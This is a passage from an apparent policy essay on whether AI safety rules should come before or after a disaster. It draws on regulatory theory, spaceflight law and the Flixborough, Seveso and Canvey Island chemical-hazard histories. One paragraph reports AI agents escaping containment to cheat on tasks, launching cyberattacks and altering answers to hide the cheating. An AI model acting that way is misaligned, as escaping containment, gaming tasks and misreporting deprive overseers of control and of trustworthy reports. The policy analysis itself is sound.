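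Critics of both think they would put too much power in too few hands. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the teaching organisation fast.ai, objected to proposed frontier rules because the few people with full access to a powerful model would have far more power than everyone else. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted by Marketing AI Institute, asks how anyone could prove a superintelligence safe without building it. He concludes that a ban would end with a group of governments, which already have armies and police, building it themselves. Scher and colleagues answer that, without a halt, one to ten people at a private company could end up in control. That is a good reply to the worry about power, but it does not explain how to produce the proof Ball asks for.

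### Rules for an accident nobody has seen

The main objection to acting first is that nobody can write good rules for an accident that has not happened. This objection is most convincing when applied to where to set the threshold. European officials could set one for chlorine because they knew what the gas does to people, however it escapes. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so they chose a cautious limit. It would ban training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese system that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and has been in public use since January 2025.

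The objection is less convincing against a duty to produce evidence, which requires the developer to work out what could go wrong. Developers can fail at this too, as chemical companies did when they dismissed severe accidents as "non credible". The physicists of 1945 could rule out setting the atmosphere on fire because they understood nuclear reactions well enough to do the calculation. AI developers have no comparable theory. Miotti cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people understand perhaps three percent of what happens inside AI models. This limited understanding makes it hard to write a good rule and equally hard to trust a developer who says no rule is needed.

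Some AI accidents have already happened. Bengio told the Security Council that AI agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. Lawmakers can write rules against this behaviour now, although a much more capable system might fail differently.

Historical evidence could answer more of the objection. The best evidence would be a regime, created before any disaster, whose rules covered the accident that eventually happened or at least reduced the harm. An accident-free record would prove less, since the operators may have been lucky or the hazard may never have been real. Where rules were drafted before a disaster but passed after it, historians can compare the draft with the inquiry's findings. If the inquiry found a cause that no draft had addressed, the objection would hold for that hazard.

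It also matters whether regulators relaxed early rules that turned out to be too strict. Nuclear power and gene splicing are good test cases, because both had official controls while their worst accidents were still hypothetical. If regulators in those fields could correct their mistakes, a badly placed first threshold for AI would be a much smaller problem.

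## The view that binding rules should wait for evidence

People who would wait before regulating AI doubt that regulators correct their early mistakes. An unnecessary rule soon has defenders, including companies that have paid to comply with it, and it can keep a safer product off the market for years without anyone noticing. Few of these people want no law at all. They would enforce existing law, prepare to cope with accidents, and add new rules once experience had shown what goes wrong.

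### Preventing harm or recovering from it

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared two ways of dealing with danger, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting a harm and preventing it, for example by banning a drug. *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (2007) quotes his definition of resilience as "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest". Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy because people become safer by making mistakes and learning from them.

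Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation works only if officials know what harm to expect, how likely it is, and which remedy will work without making things worse. Suppose officials have a 60 percent chance of being right about each, and the three are independent. They will get all three right only about 22 percent of the time, and much of the money they spend in the other cases will be wasted. Spending on a good hospital is less likely to be wasted than spending on a flood wall, because a hospital also helps in an epidemic or an accident nobody thought of.

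Precautions also cost money that might have saved lives elsewhere. Wildavsky and Wildavsky quote an estimate by the lawyer Peter Huber that a 15 percent rise in income improves a 45-year-old factory worker's safety about as much as removing every hazard from the workplace. Under the precautionary principle, which San Francisco wrote into law in 2003, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious or irreversible harm. Wildavsky and Wildavsky object that this assumes the protection does no harm of its own. Their general point is sound, though Huber's figure probably overstates the effect of income on safety, because healthy people also find it easier to earn more.

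Drug regulation, Wildavsky's own example of anticipation, suggests that officials can sometimes manage with much less knowledge. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the manufacturer's safety data were inadequate. She had not predicted that the drug would deform thousands of babies in countries that allowed its sale, and she did not need to, because the law required the manufacturer to show that it was safe. But Congress had passed that law in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 Americans, so the case is poor evidence that such laws can come before a disaster.

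In *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated four days after the Three Mile Island reactor accident, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All", arguing that accidents show risk is part of life. Three Mile Island was a favorable test of that thesis, since it killed nobody at the time and left the industry able to learn from it. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent harm on a large scale. Resilience requires survivors with enough resources to recover, so his theory supports delaying binding rules on AI only if early AI accidents leave such survivors.

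### A dilemma that both sides use

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a "dilemma of control". When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Nobody in 1900 could have written sensible rules about how cars would shape cities, and by 1970 millions of people lived in places where they could not buy food without a car. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes the early ignorance to the fact that a young technology is still changing and many of its effects appear only once people use it on a large scale.

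Both sides can cite the Collingridge dilemma, using its first half to argue for waiting and its second to argue for rules now. The bioethicist Wendell Wallach prefers early controls to rules that arrive after a technology is entrenched or "something major has already gone wrong". Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes this as a restatement of the dilemma, then argues against it. Chesterman (2023) applies the dilemma to AI and concludes that the real question is when to regulate an emerging technology.

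The dilemma cannot settle that question without an estimate of which mistake would be harder to undo. Collingridge had little faith in better forecasts, and advised people to prefer decisions they could easily reverse. For AI, applying this advice depends partly on how a model is released. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so it may be reasonable to let people use it and see what happens. But the company cannot withdraw an open-weight model, whose working files anyone may download, once thousands of people have copied it. The advice also applies to laws, where it supports rules that expire unless the legislature renews them.

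### The case for waiting on AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the most developed case for treating AI as Wildavsky would. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, first set out that case, with resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks and reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. They warned that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence could make things much worse. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

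*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. It says such measures need a stronger justification, especially if something less restrictive would work.

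Those who would wait for evidence doubt that limits on releasing AI models would work for long. Inspectors can watch for enriched uranium, but the basic methods for building AI are widely known, and other developers can match the leading models within months. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to models over the internet, and perhaps the movement of researchers. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It eventually gave up most of the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

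Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make the targets of an attack harder to damage. The internet became safer through better browsers, faster patching and rewards for people who reported flaws. Governments could now pay for similar work in hospitals, schools and power grids. Against biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI. In the RAND study *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes the related economic argument that countries that cope better with ordinary AI accidents could gain a decisive competitive advantage over time.

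The encryption example is a good warning against controls that cannot be enforced, but the May essay deals mainly with people misusing AI. If a company loses control of its model, the company is directly responsible, and Congress could pass a safety-case law without bypassing the usual legislative process. On Narayanan and Kapoor's scale, such a law would be extraordinary only in acting before the harm. They already support transparency and auditing requirements, and they rate government testing before release as a fairly mild intervention.

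They also admit that Washington has done little to build resilience, their alternative, because it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while the president can act alone to restrict a few companies. They concede that government action on cybersecurity might have reduced the harm in the internet's early years, when teenagers could bring down major websites. Resilience also has to be built in advance, so a government that puts it off until after an accident will have neither restrictions nor resilience when the accident happens.

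Lind (2026) defends waiting on more general grounds. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, published in September, he argues that existing laws, modified where necessary, can deal with any threat from AI. He notes that President Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, had both just pointed to laws already in force. He sees little sense in a single AI law because he regards AI as a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce and defence. He is also sceptical of letting the industry regulate itself, because most successful examples of self-regulation come from low-risk fields such as video games.

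Lind's approach suits harms that appear where people use AI. A medical regulator can judge a diagnostic program without a theory of superintelligence. But no medical or banking regulator is responsible for a model that escapes from its developer's computers before anyone has sold it, and prosecutors would normally act after the damage had occurred.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects some new legislation and wants to keep it modest. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for Cato in November, Londono (2026) observes that members of the incoming Congress want heavy-handed rules but would face a veto from a president who prefers a light touch. Londono sees this as a chance for a compromise that addresses the core concerns without sacrificing innovation. The White House has favoured a voluntary accord with AI companies.

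### Spaceflight, where Congress made waiting the law

The United States has tried waiting as a formal policy. In December 2004, when private companies were hoping to sell trips to space, Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from writing most safety rules for the people on board until something had gone wrong.

The U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements* sets out the exceptions. The government may restrict a design feature or operating practice if it has caused a death or serious injury on a licensed or permitted commercial human flight, or contributed to an unplanned event that posed a high risk of either. Each rule must describe the event that justified it. If FAA engineers conclude from drawings that a hatch is likely to jam, they cannot write a rule against that design until one has jammed in flight and put people in danger.

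Congress never suspended protection for people on the ground. The FAA's *Human Space Flight* explains that operators must also provide life support and fire suppression, and complete a successful test flight before carrying passengers. Instead of a safety certificate, passengers get a written warning that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and they sign a consent form.

The ban was supposed to end after eight years, in December 2012. Congress has changed the date eight times, sometimes adding only about two months, and the ban now runs until 1 January 2028. If it ends then, it will have lasted 23 years.

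One accident has met the conditions for a rule. In 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up on a test flight, killing one crew member and injuring another. The FAA issued no new rules, and the accident investigators did not recommend any, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). The investigators did find that the designers had not guarded against a single pilot error, which is the kind of weakness a safety case should reveal before a flight.

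By May 2025 no paying passenger had died, which the industry could reasonably cite as a reason to wait. A SpaceX executive told the Senate that premature rules could "risk freezing the industry at an early stage" and slow the development of safer vehicles. Companies were flying different designs, and a rule written in 2005 for a small rocket plane might have made little sense for a capsule returning from orbit.

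The safety record, however, contains less information than it seems to. There had been 36 suborbital flights with one catastrophic failure, and 15 orbital flights with none. Even if each orbital flight had an 18 percent chance of catastrophe, 15 successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty. NASA, which buys seats for its astronauts, required companies to show by analysis of their designs that the chance of losing a crew was no more than 1 in 270, rather than waiting for enough flights to measure the risk. NASA had the expertise and bargaining power to obtain the kind of evidence that Congress had stopped the regulator from demanding for everyone else.

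Waiting also produced less knowledge than Congress had hoped. Congress intended the learning period, as the law calls it, to give companies time to agree on their own safety standards. RAND reviewed the policy for the FAA in 2023 and did not find that the ban had helped to develop those standards or make the industry ready for regulation. Companies were reluctant to share safety data with competitors, and the FAA suspected that they had less incentive to write standards because no rules were in prospect. The companies' representatives still wanted the ban extended, and the industry's advisory committee thought it might take decades for flights to become routine enough to regulate.

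Space tourists choose the risk and sign a form acknowledging it. People harmed by an escaped AI system would have done neither, so the closer precedent for AI is the rules protecting people on the ground, which Congress did not postpone.

### How well informed are rules written after an accident?

Waiting makes sense only if lawmakers know more when they act. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, has shown that they may know surprisingly little. Her 2005 article *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* examined the law that Congress passed in July 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. One provision barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audited. Researchers had already studied whether such sales led to worse audits, and most of the studies Romano reviewed found no sign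 that they did. Congress largely ignored this research and adopted proposals that had been circulating for years.

In *Regulating in the Dark* (2012), Romano argued that legislators typically write financial law during a crisis, before anyone understands it, using whatever proposals are at hand, and that the law is then hard to change. In 2009 Congress created a commission to investigate the causes of the financial crisis, but President Obama signed the main reform act in July 2010, six months before the commission reported. Romano recommended that such laws expire after a few years unless Congress reviews and renews them.

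Romano's evidence is a problem for anyone who keeps a bill ready for the next disaster, because a bill prepared in advance can still be wrong. It is equally a problem for people who would wait for an accident to teach them what to do. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replied to Romano in 2012 that if legislators wait until the crisis is over, the public will have lost interest while the industry is still lobbying. If both are right, lawmakers can pass strong rules only during a crisis, when they know least about what those rules should be.

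*Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, is less gloomy. Its ten case studies cover offshore oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in several rich democracies. Some governments made cosmetic changes, while others tightened standards, required more disclosure or reorganised the regulator. The same accident could also lead to opposite policies. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan, Germany shut eight reactors and decided to close the rest, while France kept its reactors and worked to make them safer. Both countries had the same facts about Fukushima, so knowledge of the accident cannot explain why their policies differed.

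The editors recommend permanent, expert bodies to investigate crises and propose reforms. The United States has one for air crashes, but it took four years to establish why TWA Flight 800 exploded, and Congress acted before it finished. Accidents can therefore greatly improve rules, but mainly those written after a competent investigation. A country that wants to learn from its first serious AI accident needs to have investigators, and a law requiring companies to preserve and hand over evidence, in place beforehand.

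### Principles first, details later

A government can also pass a general law now and leave most of the details until it knows more. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for frontier AI. A principle might require developers to make their systems safe and secure, while a rule might require them to test for dangerous abilities with a particular protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and make it clear what companies must do, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues would begin mainly with principles, have regulators and outside experts closely watch how companies apply them, and urgently build up the regulator's staff and expertise. The law would probably become more specific over time.

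The proposal starts from the ignorance that worried Wildavsky and Collingridge. Schuett and colleagues assume that people understand the risks poorly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. They also assume that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest, so they do not propose leaving the companies unregulated. They think a regulator with limited expertise is better at judging a company's precautions than at designing them.

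A duty to be "safe and secure" means little if nobody at the regulator can tell when a company has breached it. Britain's 1974 Act also began with general duties, and the detailed regulations for chemical plants took another ten years. A similar delay would probably be too long for AI, so a principles-first law needs funding for staff from the start and deadlines for the regulator to review whether to add specific rules.

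Approval regulation, which bars a company from selling a product until the government has accepted the evidence for it, requires more knowledge from the start. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, and his co-author Carson Ezell examined whether it would suit frontier AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Approval works well for medicines because a pill has a fixed composition, trials can measure its main risks, most of the harm falls on people who take it after approval, and one company is responsible. AI fits badly on each count. As advocates of checks before training point out, a model can change after its tests and do harm before its release. Nobody can reliably estimate the odds of its worst effects, and several firms may share in building and deploying it.

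Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval could become workable later, as governments learn from lighter kinds of regulation and from better tests. Yoshua Bengio's proposal to license training as well as release would address some of the harm that occurs before a sale, but it would require evidence even earlier. Starting with lighter duties is therefore sensible if a catastrophe is unlikely in the first few years, but risky otherwise. Governments can also loosen early rules, as American officials did with their controls on gene splicing.

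### Where the three views part

Evidence could settle much of the disagreement between people who expect rules only after a disaster, people who want them before one and people who would wait for evidence. They disagree about whether past major-hazard regimes needed disasters, and it would take several regimes created before a disaster to show that legislators are likely to act without one. They also disagree about whether AI will produce a survivable warning and whether rules written in advance work. If such rules usually addressed the wrong danger and nobody corrected them, Wildavsky's preference for resilience would be much more persuasive, even to people who fear the first accident.

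## Flixborough and Seveso: what was in place before and after

Britain was already reforming its safety law when the Flixborough chemical works exploded on 1 June 1974. Inspectors had been warning about large chemical plants since the 1960s, and in January 1974 the government had introduced a bill to carry out recommendations from 1972. That bill became the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act on 31 July, so the Act is weaker evidence that safety law follows disasters than its date suggests. But in June 1974 no law required a chemical company to work out its worst possible accidents and show how it would prevent them, and none did for another ten years.

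### Warnings before the explosion

Chemical plants grew quickly after the Second World War because a larger plant could make each tonne more cheaply. *Flixborough*, Turney's paper on the lessons of the disaster, notes that the capacity of some units processing hydrocarbons rose tenfold in the 20 years before 1975. The bigger plants held more material that could burn, explode or poison people, and many stood close to houses.

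In the annual report for 1967, the Chief Inspector of Factories wrote that manufacturers were storing and using hazardous materials in quantities "often measured in thousands of tons", and that even flour could be a major hazard in a very large silo. The Chief Inspector said it was hard to do much about this because precautions could cost many thousands of pounds and the accidents they were meant to prevent were often extremely unlikely. Inspectors had to weigh both against the scale of the possible disaster. The Robens committee quoted the passage in its report, which Payne (2018) reproduced for an Australian parliamentary committee in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*.

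The inspectors' concern was based partly on past accidents, most of which Barrell recalls had happened abroad. At Feyzin in France in 1966, gas from a propane storage sphere drifted to a road and caught fire, and the explosions that followed killed at least 15 people. Britain had also had smaller accidents. In 1969 cyclohexane, the liquid that later exploded at Flixborough, ignited at an ICI nylon factory on Teesside and killed two men, as a local MP reminded the Commons (Hansard, 1974). These accidents worried specialists, but few other people in Britain associated them with a general danger from chemical plants.

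Officials first responded with planning advice. In 1969 factory inspectors and planning officials set up a working group on where to put hazardous factories. Early in 1972 the Department of the Environment sent local authorities a list of dangerous substances with a quantity for each, and advised them to consult the Factory Inspectorate before permitting any development that might hold more. These quantities were an early version of the thresholds in later law, but they were only advisory. The advice also missed many changes at existing sites, because a company could often replace a harmless process with a dangerous one in the same building without asking the planners, and usually without telling the factory inspectors.

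The Robens committee proposed much stronger controls. Barbara Castle, the employment secretary, had appointed the committee in May 1970, after an attempt to merge the main safety statutes stalled. In *Risk, Responsibility and Robens*, Sirrs traces the pressure for reform to rising accident figures, outdated laws, new industrial risks and a disaster in another industry. In 1966 a heap of colliery waste had slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, 116 of them schoolchildren. No miner died, so the law did not require the colliery manager to report the deaths. Castle therefore asked the committee to consider the safety of the public as well as of workers.

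In July 1972 the committee reported that planning controls were "full of loopholes" as a protection against industrial hazards. It wanted direct controls over dangerous substances, and a special unit of highly qualified inspectors to enforce them. It was wary of licensing in general, because licences take a lot of staff to administer and can encourage companies to leave safety to the licensing authority. But it recommended licences for a small number of very hazardous sites, such as bulk stores of dangerous chemicals. The committee did not propose a safety case. The Chief Inspector came close in a report published the same year, writing that many plants would need "a very detailed calculation" of what might go wrong.

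Two years passed before Parliament acted on the report. According to *Why Robens?* (Ashton, 2022), the main obstacle was government departments fighting to keep their own inspectorates. In May 1973, more than a year before Flixborough, an opposition speaker called the delay "outrageous" in a debate (Hansard, 1973). William Whitelaw, the Conservative employment secretary, presented a bill in January 1974. Labour continued with it after taking office in March, and a Commons committee was going through the text when the Flixborough works exploded.

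### The bypass pipe

Nypro, the company that ran the works, made caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. Since 1972 its process had involved passing air through cyclohexane, which burns much like petrol. The cyclohexane flowed through six large reactors at 155°C, far above its normal boiling point, and only pressure kept it liquid. If a large pipe broke, much of the liquid would turn to vapour almost at once.

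On 27 March 1974 staff found cyclohexane leaking from a crack in the fifth reactor. To keep production going, they removed the reactor and connected the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe 20 inches wide. The openings were at different heights, so the pipe had to bend. Scaffolding supported it, and flexible metal bellows joined it to the reactors at each end. HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* notes that nobody drew the design or calculated the forces on the bent pipe and its bellows. The works engineer had left earlier that year, and none of the remaining senior staff recognised that they were dealing with a serious mechanical problem.

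The plant ran on the bypass for about two months. Staff shut it down at the end of May to repair a leak, and the bypass pipe gave way on the afternoon of Saturday 1 June as they were restarting the plant. Many tons of cyclohexane escaped, formed a cloud and exploded with the force of 15 to 45 tons of TNT. The explosion killed 28 people at the works, 18 of them in the control room, and injured another 36. Outside the works, the police recorded 53 casualties, and hundreds more people had minor injuries. The official inquiry counted damage to 1,821 houses and 167 shops and factories (Department of Employment, *The Flixborough disaster*, 1975), while Williams gives 1,821 as the total for all three. The explosion also destroyed the main office block, and many more people would have been on the site on a weekday.

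Some safety law applied to the works, but it was a poor substitute for a major-hazard regime. An Act of 1928 required Nypro to hold licences from the local authority for the flammable liquids it stored. It was storing about 434,000 gallons, including 330,000 of cyclohexane, but had licences for only 8,500. The missing licences had no effect on the explosion, but the inquiry concluded that such an ineffective licensing system was useless. Specialist chemical inspectors had also visited the works in November 1973, four months before the bypass was fitted.

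Earlier warnings had covered this kind of plant, but not the way this one failed. Officials had mainly worried about how much material companies stored and how close it was to houses. The Flixborough works stood among fields, which probably saved many lives, and the cyclohexane escaped from equipment in use rather than from a storage tank. The inquiry found that nobody involved in designing or building the plant had thought a major disaster could happen instantaneously. Nypro was preparing a disaster plan, but it was for an emergency that worsened gradually.

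This partly supports the objection that nobody can write good rules for an accident that has not happened. Rules drafted in 1972 would probably have dealt with tank sizes and distances, and could easily have missed a badly designed pipe. A more general duty to study what might go wrong, and to repeat the study before changing the plant, would have had a better chance of catching it. Turney thinks that a formal review of every modification, together with sound design principles, would almost certainly have prevented the disaster. ICI was already using a suitable method, HAZOP, in which a team works through a design and asks what would happen if each part did not behave as intended. It is harder to know whether managers anxious to restart production would have done the review properly.

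### What the explosion did to the bill

Two days after the explosion, Michael Foot, the Labour employment secretary, told the Commons that the bill already before it would provide for the licensing of some chemical plants. He presented the bill as evidence that the government had known it was doing too little. MPs did not rewrite the bill in response to the disaster, and according to Ashton, the Act passed in July differed only slightly from Whitelaw's January bill.

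Neither the Health and Safety Commission, the body that would propose new regulations, nor HSE existed at the time of Flixborough. The British Safety Council's *HSE at 50* (2025) confirms that the Act creating them became law on 31 July 1974. The Commission followed in October, and HSE's *Health and Safety Executive turns 50* (2025) dates HSE's launch to 1 January 1975. Williams, however, writes that both bodies were formed just before Flixborough and that HSE then appointed a committee of experts on major hazards. That chronology would make Flixborough the first failure of the new system, although the old one was still in place.

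Foot announced the expert committee on 27 June 1974. He said in Hansard (1974) that the new Commission would have had to take up major hazards anyway, because Robens had recommended it, but that he wanted to start at once. He also set up a major hazards organisation in his own department and arranged for the Explosives Inspectorate to join it. Robens had called for a special unit like this in 1972. The government created one within weeks of the explosion, which had "concentrated the minds of politicians", according to Commercial Motor's *Q Do you think the recent Flixborough disaster is likely* (1974).

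At the same sitting, a Labour MP, Bob Cryer, warned that the bill would not prevent another Flixborough. Foot replied that his department would take such criticism into account in drawing up regulations "within the next few months". The first regulations written specifically for major-hazard sites came eight years later.

### From committee to binding duty

The Commission settled the task of the expert committee, the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards, in November 1974 (Hansard, 1974), and the committee began work in January 1975. Its first report, in 1976, set out the three-part strategy behind the later rules, including the use of threshold quantities to identify dangerous sites. The committee published two more reports, in 1979 and 1984.

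While the committee worked, officials relied mostly on advice. A minister told Parliament in May 1975 that HSE was advising local authorities about the risks of particular sites (Hansard, 1975). HSE first recommended a wide belt without new housing around each hazardous site, then adjusted the distances as it learned more about how far a fire or gas cloud could reach. Barrell, who worked on this advice, called it "a very public learning curve". Critics blamed HSE for making land unusable and frightening nearby residents.

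The Commission published draft regulations in 1978, which Barrell discussed in detail in *Assessment of Chemical Plant for the Proposed Hazardous Installations (Notification and Survey) Regulations*. Companies would have to notify HSE if they held more than a set quantity of a listed substance. Those with at least ten times that quantity would also have to send in a detailed survey of the hazards and precautions, which was already close to a safety case.

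Britain never brought the survey rules into force because the government decided to wait for a directive that the European Communities had begun preparing on the same subject. The notification duty took effect alone in 1983, under regulations made the year before. The safety-case regulations followed at the end of 1984, and their duties took effect in stages. In December 1984, Barrell expected operators of existing plants to need emergency plans by April 1985 and safety cases by January 1989, six months before the directive's deadline.

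| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Inspector's report for 1967, published in 1968 | Flixborough, 1 June 1974 | about 6 years |
| Robens report, 19 July 1972 | Flixborough | 22 months |
| Flixborough | Health and Safety at Work etc. Act, 31 July 1974 | 2 months |
| Flixborough | Duty to notify hazardous sites, 1983 | more than 8 years |
| Flixborough | Safety-case regulations, December 1984 | 10½ years |
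| Flixborough | Deadline for existing sites' safety cases, 8 July 1989 | 15 years |

More than twice as much time passed between the disaster and a full set of safety cases as between the first warning and the disaster. Robens had complained that regulations under the old factory laws took an average of five years from first draft to final text. Under the new Act, the main duties for chemical plants took about six years from the 1978 draft. Flixborough made major hazards a higher priority for the government, but it did not speed up the technical work or the negotiations.

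The 1974 Act had already given ministers the power to make regulations, so officials could keep working on them during this delay without having to persuade Parliament to pass a new statute. A policy window normally closes long before ten years have passed, and a separate chemical safety bill might well have failed once the public lost interest. An enabling act for AI could likewise make it possible to introduce rules after public interest fades, provided that somebody continued to work on them.

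### Seveso and the European directive

The chemical works near Seveso, north of Milan, made trichlorophenol, an ingredient of pesticides and disinfectants. On 10 July 1976 a reactor there overheated and released a cloud containing the dioxin TCDD. The cloud contaminated almost 2,000 hectares. The company took more than a week to tell the authorities what was in it, and the authorities began evacuating residents only about two weeks after the release. Most of the animals recorded as dead in later accounts were slaughtered by the authorities to keep dioxin out of food.

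Britain had already had an accident with the process used at Seveso. In 1968 an explosion at the Coalite works in Bolsover, Derbyshire, killed a chemist, and dozens of workers later developed chloracne, a skin disease that dioxin causes. The accident got little attention outside the area and led to no law on major hazards. Three months after Seveso, Bolsover's MP, Dennis Skinner, asked whether production there should continue. The minister answered that the Commission would first spend three months collecting reactions to the expert committee's new report (Hansard, 1976).

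That report shows that much of the thinking behind the European directive was older than Seveso. The British committee had been at work for 18 months when the reactor overheated. France passed a new law on hazardous installations on 19 July 1976, nine days after the release, which was too soon for Seveso to have prompted it. Williams lists other recent European accidents, at Feyzin and Beek, alongside Seveso as reasons for the growing concern, and Flixborough had happened less than three years before European officials took up the subject.

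British officials then tried to make the directive resemble their own plans. In May 1978, talks on a draft were still informal, and HSE's negotiators knew that it needed to be compatible with rules based on the expert committee's first report (Hansard, 1978). The European Commission made its formal proposal in July 1979, and governments adopted the directive in June 1982, almost six years after Seveso. Barrell and Williams both say that Britain had a major influence on the result. They worked for HSE and had reason to think well of its efforts, but the dates support them, since the British draft of 1978 already included a list of substances, thresholds and a written study of hazards at the larger sites.

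Seveso probably had more influence on which sites the directive covered. The danger at Flixborough came from a large quantity of an ordinary industrial liquid, whereas a very small amount of dioxin poisoned the land around Seveso. The directive therefore set some very low thresholds and protected the environment as well as people. The low thresholds made a large difference in Britain, where most of the sites that needed safety cases held relatively small amounts of very dangerous material. Barrell's doubts about requiring safety cases from those sites suggest that HSE might have chosen a narrower system on its own.

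Seveso also turned a British project into a European one. Without the disaster, Britain might have adopted its survey rules in about 1980, several years before it actually had a safety-case regime, and countries with no plans of their own might have done nothing. The disaster may therefore have delayed binding duties in Britain, the country best prepared for them, even though it brought them to the rest of the Community.

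### Canvey Island, where nothing had exploded

Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, had about 30,000 residents and many oil, gas and chemical stores. MPs had debated the risk of fire there in November 1970. The island's MP, Sir Bernard Braine, told the Commons on 3 June 1974 that companies kept 1,200 tons of cyclohexane within a few hundred yards of people's homes and were going to build two more oil refineries. He added that the environment secretary had refused, in the two weeks before Flixborough, to hold an inquiry into the total risk. Foot replied that storing cyclohexane was different from processing it, but he did not rule out a wider investigation.

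Ministers changed their minds after the disaster at Flixborough, in Lincolnshire, and a public inquiry into one of the refineries. In 1976 they asked the Health and Safety Commission to study the whole area, and HSE published the results as *Canvey* in 1978. The study was only partly foresight. No disaster on the island had prompted it, but residents had been asking for something similar for years and got it only after Flixborough.

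HSE used specialists from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, who had developed their methods for nuclear reactors. They listed the ways each site could release something dangerous and estimated how often each release would happen. Then they calculated how far the fire, blast or poisonous gas would spread and how many people it would reach. The study also considered whether an accident at one site could set off another at a neighbouring site, which an operator looking only at its own plant might have overlooked.

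The average resident's estimated chance of becoming a casualty was roughly 5 in 10,000 a year. For 30,000 people, that is an average of 15 casualties a year. Most years would have none, but one accident every 200 years that killed or injured 3,000 people would give the same average. HSE still concluded that the existing sites could stay open if their operators made improvements, and that new development could go ahead. Many residents were unconvinced. A second report in 1981 gave much lower figures, partly because companies had made changes and partly because the analysts had replaced some very cautious assumptions.

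The two reports had a lasting effect on how regulators studied major hazards. Barrell called them "fundamental, indeed seminal" to the assessment of risks to the public. Planning permission for a large petrochemical development at Mossmorran in Scotland required consultants to carry out similar hazard surveys under HSE's supervision. But the Canvey study did not oblige chemical companies elsewhere to assess their own sites. The study shows that a government can estimate the risk of a disaster before it happens, but that publishing the estimate does not by itself create a duty to act on it.

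### Would Britain have acted without Flixborough?

Barrell, a senior HSE official working on major hazards, thought Flixborough did more than any other event to focus specialists' attention on them. It also changed how the public saw large industrial plants and "produced a 'political' will for control". Barrell was well placed to judge, but the comment came ten years after the explosion and cannot show what would have happened without it.

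The claim is too strong if it refers to the 1974 Act. Both main parties supported the bill before the explosion, and it would almost certainly have passed that year. It is also hard to credit Flixborough with the basic ideas, because officials were already using a list of substances and quantities, and Robens had proposed a special unit and licences. Neither the knowledge nor the enabling act depended on a chemical disaster in Britain, although Aberfan and accidents abroad had influenced both.

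Barrell is more convincing about the binding duties. For six years after the Chief Inspector's warning, chemical companies received advice but had no comprehensive legal duty to assess and control their major hazards. Flixborough prompted the creation of an expert committee within weeks, and its work led to the 1982 regulations and strongly influenced those of 1984. In fairness, officials in the early 1970s could not have used the new Act before it existed, and Robens had asked for strict controls on dangerous sites. Officials would probably have written some rules eventually, even without the disaster. But with no public pressure, and with industry worried about the cost, those rules could easily have come later or covered fewer sites.

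Seveso complicates the comparison because, even without Flixborough, Britain would have had to carry out the directive that the European Communities prepared after Seveso. A fair test of whether Britain needed a disaster would have to remove both accidents, and the record contains no date by which the duties would then have become law. The safety-case regime was not anticipatory, since Britain enacted it after a disaster at home and under a European law that was also a response to one in Italy.

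The political will that Barrell described also had limits. In 1972, before either disaster, Robens had recommended licences for the most hazardous sites, and Foot told the Commons two days after the explosion that the bill would make them possible. The 1984 regulations, adopted after both disasters, were weaker on this point. They required only a safety case, which HSE did not have to approve.

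## Piper Alpha, Longford and Macondo: rules drafted but not applied

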